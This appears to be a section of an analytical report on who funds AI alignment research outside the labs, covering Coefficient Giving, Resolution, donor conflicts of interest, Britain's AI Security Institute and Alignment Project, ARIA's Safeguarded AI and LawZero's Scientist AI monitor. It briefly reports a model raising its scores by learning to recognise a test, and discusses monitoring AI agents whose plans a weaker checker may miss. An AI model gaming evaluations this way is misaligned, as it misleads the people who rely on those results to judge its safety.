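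### The 2025 request for proposals

Coefficient Giving began its return to technical work in early 2025 with an open request for proposals. It planned to give at least $40 million within a few months, and possibly much more. Berger, its chief executive, later explained that better models had made it easier to test safety ideas by experiment. He thought the field had enough promising lines of research by then but lacked money and talent.

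In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen list the kinds of technical research they value, then refer readers to the request. The list includes training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, including ways for people to supervise systems that are hard to judge. It also includes detecting bad behaviour, for instance through interpretability or AI control, and making safeguards hard to defeat. These areas overlap a good deal with the labs' own research, so the request was more likely to increase the number of people working on them than to fill the gaps the labs had left.

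The foundation simplified its approval process for the request. Including grants from outside the request, it made more than 200 technical grants that year, averaging just under $800,000 each. Berger credits the request with helping to more than triple the total.

Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi, professors who work on making AI systems safer and more reliable, received one award of that period, worth $412,500 over two years (University of Waterloo, *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant*, 2025). That is about $206,000 a year for a whole team, well below the lowest salary in Anthropic's alignment advert. Small university grants are a cheap way to fund more research that doesn't need much compute.

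*Request for Proposals*, a separate call for governance research with a January 2026 deadline, offered grants typically worth $200,000 to $2 million a year for work on policy, law and international coordination. It also covered technical AI governance, so even a complete list of grants by programme wouldn't separate technical work from policy.

Coefficient Giving has since sped up its grantmaking further. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Tsimerman's grant took 12 days from the first conversation. The faster process shortens the wait for researchers but leaves fewer people to notice a bad idea.

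### Resolution

Resolution is a nonprofit led by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving. It started in June 2026 as Sequent and announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving the following month. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) puts this at about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it was founded as a nonprofit. The sum is also several times the £27 million that the British government's AISI and its partners have put into the institute's alignment grants.

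According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is unconditional and the other $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring success and compute needs. The unconditional part includes a small budget for grants to other alignment researchers. The process took six weeks.

Resolution wants to use AI to speed up alignment theory. It argues that frontier models are now good enough to make real theoretical progress, and that theorists have better ways to tell whether an answer is right than people who try to raise a score on a test. A model can raise its score by learning to recognise the test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but it can't make a false step in a proof correct by making it persuasive.

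The second claim is true of proofs, but a correct proof establishes only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. If those assumptions don't describe real neural networks, AI could produce hundreds of valid theorems that reveal little about whether a particular model is safe. Resolution plans to do rigorous experiments alongside the theory, which should help expose bad assumptions. It would also consider it progress to find obstacles that show why alignment is hard.

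Resolution intends to copy some of what makes labs fast, such as having many strong researchers work closely together with plenty of compute. It will buy tokens (the units companies charge for when someone uses a model) for automated reasoning and GPUs for small and medium experiments, but plans no large training runs. It will pay well above the usual rates at nonprofits and universities but won't match the labs' equity. If the best models for theory continue to come from frontier labs, Resolution will depend on those labs as suppliers, though it won't need their permission for each project.

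What the grant buys depends mostly on how Resolution divides it between people and compute. The calculation below assumes that each researcher costs $500,000 a year, including salary, support staff and office space.

| | All spent on researchers | Half spent on compute |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional $108 million | 216 researcher-years | 108 researcher-years |
| Full $160 million | 320 researcher-years | 160 researcher-years |

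If Resolution spent half of the full grant on compute, the rest would support 40 researchers for four years, more than METR's current technical staff of 25. If it spent the full grant on researchers, it could employ, for nearly four years, as many people as McAleese counted at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in 2025.

Resolution's grant could not come close to matching a lab's compute. At $2.50 per chip-hour, renting the roughly 870,000 H100 equivalents that OpenAI had left for research and development in late 2025 would cost about $19 billion a year, and the entire grant would last about three days. OpenAI probably pays much less, but even at a quarter of the price the grant would last less than two weeks. A grant of this size can fund as many people as a lab's safety team, as long as they choose research that doesn't need a lab's compute.

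### One funder and too few founders

Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, although Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has results. The history of the Center for AI Safety shows the danger of relying on one funder. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety* records an "exit grant" of $1.87 million from October 2023, meant to cover about one year of operations. The center survived, but losing its funder may partly explain why its technical staff halved on McAleese's lists.

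The slowdown of 2022–24 is stronger evidence, because one foundation's mistakes affected many more people and no other funder was large enough to compensate. The foundation tries to limit such errors by supporting people who disagree with it and with each other. For example, it funded groups behind two papers with opposing findings on whether language models make biological attacks easier. This approach protects against bias on particular questions, but not against a shortage of staff or a general lack of interest in a subject.

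Now the foundation has far more money, and it reports that staff time is the main limit on its impact. According to the bulletin, about 70 people there work on AI safety grants, so each would have to direct about $14 million in 2026. At the OpenAI Foundation, two people would have to direct $125 million each.

Most of Coefficient Giving's grants over $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Larger grants save staff time. Resolution's grant equals nearly 390 awards the size of the one to Poupart and Ganapathi, and assessing one organisation takes far less work than assessing 390. But with larger grants, the field also loses much more if the foundation is wrong about one leader or one research plan.

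People who can run a large research group are even harder to find. In March 2026 Berger wrote that creating a new organisation takes far more staff time per dollar than expanding an old one, though it can bring greater benefits later. He warned that, for this reason, AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. By September Coefficient Giving was on course to nearly triple its AI giving and had launched *Project Tailwind* (2026), a public search for founders.

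The foundation hopes that many of these founders will come from the frontier labs, where it thinks some staff could achieve more by starting their own projects. It is also encouraging nonprofits to budget for more compute and higher salaries. Philanthropy could therefore begin to draw senior researchers back out of the labs, but it can't remove the financial reason to stay. Berger says people the foundation tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year in safety jobs at large AI companies, and he doesn't plan to match that pay.

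### Donors with a stake in the labs

Most of Coefficient Giving's money so far has come from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose fortune began with Facebook. New philanthropic money may come largely from the AI companies themselves. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors gave away a tenth of that each year, the total would be nearly $40 billion, four to five times the Gates Foundation's annual spending.

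Anthropic's seven founders would be among the largest donors. AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge 80% of Wealth to Philanthropy* (2026) reports that each was worth about $3.7 billion in January 2026 and that they had promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Together, their pledges come to about $21 billion. Anthropic also matches its employees' donations.

Nobody knows how much of this will reach alignment research. The donors are individuals with their own interests, and Berger told Smith that his foundation had "basically no idea" what they would do. Fortune (2026) reported that one early campaign among AI workers raised $2.3 million for farm animals. But AI safety receives so little now that even a small share would matter. If 2% of $40 billion went to technical safety research, the field would receive $800 million a year, five times what Coefficient Giving spent on it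 in 2025.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, objects that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. That money came from a foundation built mainly on Facebook wealth, so the example doesn't quite fit the objection, which is more persuasive about future funding.

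This money could shrink or disappear. If a donor with $1 billion in lab shares gives away a tenth of their value each year, a 60% fall in the share price cuts the annual gift from $100 million to $40 million. That might do little harm if the crash also slowed AI development and made safety research less urgent. But if a serious accident caused the crash, money for independent investigators would shrink when the public most needed them. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) notes that effective altruism, the movement behind many of these donors, is still dealing with the downfall of an earlier champion, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried.

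The other problem is that donors can influence which research gets done. A donor who holds Anthropic shares loses money if independent researchers persuade governments to restrict Anthropic. Such a donor can quietly favor projects that help labs make better models over projects that might stop a launch, without ever asking a researcher to soften a finding. Researchers who hope for a grant can anticipate this preference and may choose their projects to suit it.

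Berger rejects the label "the Anthropic Foundation" for Coefficient Giving and doesn't think the organization has the same personal stakes in the companies' disputes. He argues that philanthropy has to pay for independent expertise because governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. This is a good argument for a funder outside the companies, but it is weaker if the funder's new donors own large parts of those companies.

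Coefficient Giving has adopted one concrete safeguard to keep its AI policy work credibly independent. When it invests in for-profit AI or biosecurity companies, it will immediately donate any equity it receives, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, will keep a financial interest in those companies. But the rule covers only Coefficient Giving's own investments, so an Anthropic employee who gives through it can keep the rest of their shares.

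Adding donors would help less if their money came from the same companies. Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, about a fifth of its total across all causes. If the new donors are mostly Anthropic staff, its funding will depend less on the couple behind Good Ventures but more on Anthropic's share price. If Anthropic goes public, donors could sell their shares soon afterwards and promise grants for several years at a time. This would help protect the grants from a crash in the share price, and donors would no longer lose money if researchers' criticism lowered it.

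The OpenAI Foundation would find this harder, because its wealth is a large stake in OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of the company, runs the foundation's work on "AI resilience", which includes model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. The foundation plans to give $1 billion to all its causes in 2026, and the bulletin's $250 million for AI safety is only a guess at this programme's share. The foundation could fund a lot of useful research on defences that every company needs, but a group that investigates OpenAI's conduct would do better to look for money elsewhere.

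## Government money for research outside the labs

Governments can fund alignment research without owning shares in a lab, so they are an alternative to donors whose wealth comes from Anthropic or OpenAI. Canada and Germany have promised up to C$300 million to LawZero, the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded. Britain has a research institute and two large grant programmes, but one has moved towards cybersecurity and the other did not open its second round as planned.

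### Institutes, grants and compute

A government can hire alignment researchers itself, give grants to people elsewhere, or provide the compute and model access that outsiders lack.

Researchers at a state institute have no product to protect, and a government is better placed than a professor to ask a company for access. But they work for ministers, who can change the institute's priorities. Britain's AI Security Institute, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. It kept working on alignment after the name changed, but a future minister could end that work without closing the institute.

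Grants give researchers more freedom, because the researchers propose the project themselves and remain employees of a university or nonprofit. The political risk comes when the grant ends and further funding depends on a new decision. The payment schedule can also cause problems. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the institute normally pays its alignment grants monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones. A university can easily cover a month's salaries while it waits, but a new nonprofit may struggle to.

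Public compute helps researchers who have a salary but lack chips, and its provider has little influence over their conclusions. It doesn't let them look inside a closed model, which would require a government to persuade the company or pass a law. Chips also age quickly, so a later government can let the support lapse by not replacing them.

### Britain's institute and its Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff. They monitor AI progress, evaluate risks to national security, and work on safeguards, alignment and control, so only some of them are alignment researchers.

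The AI Security Institute supports outside alignment research mainly through the Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with just over £15 million. The institute's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals for the project: to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, and to design systems that don't try to do them.

By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. The 60 winners will receive an average of about £450,000 each.

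Some of the winning projects are a long way from any product. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. Among other things, they are studying what an AI should remember. Designers can make a system forget something on purpose, which may let them shape its behaviour in ways that would never work on people.

At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but researchers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Their alternative follows a known probability distribution. If it works at a useful scale, developers might be able to steer training away from solutions that are simple but misaligned.

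Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect safer alternatives to current methods, so public money is filling a gap here. OpenAI, one of the fund's backers, similarly argues in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that labs are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, but "do not retain a comparative advantage" in many other areas. It adds that outside research will matter most if today's main methods stop working as AI improves.

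The fund's future is doubtful. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government promised in February that a second round would open in the summer. But the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and calls a similar programme in 2026 "unlikely", without giving a reason. The institute expects to run other academic grants, but its existing ones, described in *Grants*, are less about alignment. The Challenge Fund gives up to £200,000 a project for work on problems such as cyberattacks and misuse, and an earlier scheme funded 20 projects on how AI could disrupt markets, hospitals or energy grids.

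### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme, more than twice the funding of the Alignment Project. The programme's researchers want to replace testing with mathematical proof where they can.

Suppose an AI controls a power grid. Under their method, engineers first write a "world model", a mathematical description of how the grid responds to the AI's actions. They then write a specification, such as a maximum acceptable chance of a blackout. Finally, someone produces a proof certificate showing that the controller meets the specification if the world model is right. A fairly simple program can check the certificate, so nobody has to trust the AI or whoever wrote the proof. The world model is the weak point, because if it leaves out how the grid behaves in a storm, the proof doesn't cover storms.

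ARIA's *Funded projects* now gives the programme's aim as using "fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical cyber and cyber-physical systems". A cyber-physical system is machinery under computer control, like the power grid. The same page still describes the theory projects as working towards verifying "Safeguarded AI" systems themselves. But the programme's open call is for cybersecurity, and its emphasis seems to have moved from proving that an AI is safe to using AI to prove that other systems are safe.

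Several theory projects continue, including one at Oxford on the formal certification of AI agents. Others have closed, including Vanessa Kosoy's "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", which was probably one of the closest to alignment theory. The closed projects may have finished on time. Either way, not all of the £59 million is alignment money, because software that attackers can't break into would make a rogue AI less dangerous but no more likely to do what people intend.

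### What Britain's October 2026 plan pays for

The British government announced a large package of AI spending on October 24, 2026, but none of the named allocations is for alignment. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) puts the total of those allocations at £621 million, two-thirds of it for security.

| Security programme | Allocation |
|---|---|
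| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| Centre for finding cyber vulnerabilities | £70 million |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million |

Some of the institute's £120 million may still go to alignment research. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money is for testing AI systems, research and technical standards, and the institute already counts alignment as part of its research. If the institute spent a tenth of the new money on alignment, that would be £12 million, less than half of what the Alignment Project awarded.

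*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) mentions a larger sum, £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting public services. This probably overlaps with the October package, so adding the two would count some of the money twice.

In late November, the institute told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This warning gave the government a strong reason to spend more on alignment.

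Burnham's response was mostly about governance. He wants the G20 countries to agree on principles that include human control, openness about risks and independent checks on developers. The institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting and offer its expertise to other countries. This work may be useful, but it will take up the time of some experts who could be doing alignment research.

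### LawZero

LawZero started in June 2025 with US$30 million in private donations, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. A Gates Foundation grant then brought the total to more than US$35 million (The Logic, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*).

LawZero's public funding took longer to settle. The Canadian government said it would back the organization before naming an amount. In February 2026, Canada and Germany identified LawZero's work as "a potential area for future cooperation" in a joint declaration, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026).

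The C$300 million followed in September. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, describes the money as secured, but LawZero (2026) calls it "a commitment of up to" that amount. The commitment is firm, but C$300 million is the maximum, so the two governments could meet it by paying less. Riehl doesn't give each country's share or the conditions for payment.

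At C$1.40 to the US dollar, the full amount would be about US$214 million. That is six times what LawZero had raised from donors, and more than Resolution's $160 million from Coefficient Giving. LawZero plans to hire more researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up dedicated compute in Canada with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

The money will pay for Scientist AI, a system that would monitor AI agents and act as a guardrail. LawZero intends it to have no goals of its own, and so no reason to deceive anyone. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language that people can read. LawZero trains the checker to be as little like an agent as possible.

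Another component tracks where information from the web came from and how far to trust it. If a website claims that a medicine is dangerous, for example, the system should learn that the website made the claim, not that the medicine is dangerous. LawZero hopes this will also stop the system from picking up bad behaviour from human writing.

If Scientist AI is much weaker than the agents it watches, it may not understand their plans well enough to see the harm in them, unless checking a plan turns out to be much easier than making one. Compute therefore matters more to LawZero than to most alignment groups. If LawZero spent half of the full C$300 million on renting H100s at $2.50 an hour each, it would have about 1,600 of them for three years. That is about 0.2% of the compute OpenAI had for research and development at the end of 2025.

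LawZero says it is a nonprofit partly to protect itself from "market and government pressures". Governments could still put pressure on it, though the market can't put much on it now. If Canada and Germany pay the full amount, they will have provided around 85% of all the money it has raised. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, presents the research as a way to build AI "on Canadian terms", which is a different aim from making AI safe everywhere. But having two government funders makes LawZero less vulnerable to a single election.

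### The United States, the European Union and China

Public support takes other forms elsewhere, and it is harder to tell how much of it goes to alignment research. The US government's National AI Research Resource pilot supports AI research in general. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where Paul Christiano works part-time, can draw on alignment expertise but is not mainly an alignment group.

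The European AI Office is a regulator. The Chinese state presumably pays for some of the safety research at the country's universities, but how much is unclear. The British, Canadian and German sums are therefore a minimum for public spending worldwide.

### How strong a counterweight is public money?

To be a counterweight to the labs, a programme needs substantial funding that doesn't depend on them. Some of its researchers also need access to frontier models, and the funding has to last long enough for researchers to build careers on it. None of the four programmes clearly meets all of these conditions.

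| | Scale | Lab money | Access to frontier models | Lasting support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff, some on alignment | Mainly a government budget | Priority access, by agreement | More money in 2026, but none set aside for alignment |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | At least a fifth | Cloud compute and credits | Second round did not open as planned |
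| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Public agency | Little need for it | Has moved towards cybersecurity |
| LawZero | Up to C$300 million | Very little | Building its own system | Depends on two governments |

The Alignment Project is small even by philanthropic standards. Its £27 million (about $36 million) is less than a quarter of what Coefficient Giving gave for technical safety research in 2025 alone. In *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, Quinn asked whether safety investment like this can keep pace with the industry's growth, and at its present size it can't. LawZero's money would make a real difference if most of it arrives.

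The institute has by far the best access, but it doesn't share it with the people it funds. A professor with an Alignment Project grant may get free credits to query a frontier model and advice from the institute's researchers, but not access to the model's activations. The institute's own access depends on the companies' cooperation. Liam Byrne, a member of parliament, complained to Andy Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. In the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham says he wants independent experts to check the labs' risk management, possibly from inside the companies, but this is still a proposal.

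Political support for the institute looks fairly secure. It has survived a change of governing party, and Burnham, who leads a Labour government, credited his Conservative predecessor Rishi Sunak with founding it. Support for alignment research is weaker. The institute's main alignment fund missed its second round in the same year that ministers found another £120 million for the institute. Voters can see cyberattacks on hospitals and ministries but not a misaligned future system, so money for "AI security" will tend to go to defending against cyberattacks unless someone reserves part of it for alignment.

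### Can a fund that labs help pay for be independent?

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic was one of the original backers, and Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also contribute. Few of the individual amounts are public, so the labs' share could be well above a fifth. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reports one public amount, a C$1 million pledge from Canada's safety institute, which is about a tenth of OpenAI's contribution.

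OpenAI says its money doesn't influence which projects are selected and only lets the fund support more of those that reviewers have already approved. This is quite convincing for the first round, because OpenAI joined after the experts had finished their reviews. At the average grant size, its contribution paid for about 12 of the 60 projects, so the other 48 or so could have gone ahead without it. But the argument doesn't apply to Anthropic, which was involved from the start, and it offers little reassurance about later rounds. A backer that dislikes what a fund supports can stop paying, and the organisers know this when they choose the next projects.

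Labs can also have influence without giving money. The AI Security Institute says that expert advisers will guide the Alignment Project's direction. One of them, Zico Kolter, heads the safety committee of OpenAI's board, and another, Sydney Levine, is a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. Bengio is also an adviser, and his nonprofit, LawZero, is one of the 60 grantees. These ties don't show that anyone steered a grant, and a panel without them would probably know much less about alignment. But because of them, the fund's independence depends more on its reviewers and moderation board than on its list of backers.

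Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab depends on the companies far more. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts its backing at up to £300 million, of which only £100 million is government money. The rest is model credits, compute, access and technical help from OpenAI and Anthropic. If both companies withdrew, the lab would lose up to two-thirds of its resources. Depending on them would also make it hard for the lab to criticise the models it runs on.

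The Alignment Project can reasonably count as independent for the research it now funds. OpenAI's partial funding doesn't make a theorem about optimisers less true, and the labs benefit from better methods whoever discovers them. But the project would be a poor source of money for investigating a lab's conduct or testing its safety claims. A government would do better to fund that work entirely itself, which at the Alignment Project's scale would take a very small part of what Britain has just promised for AI.
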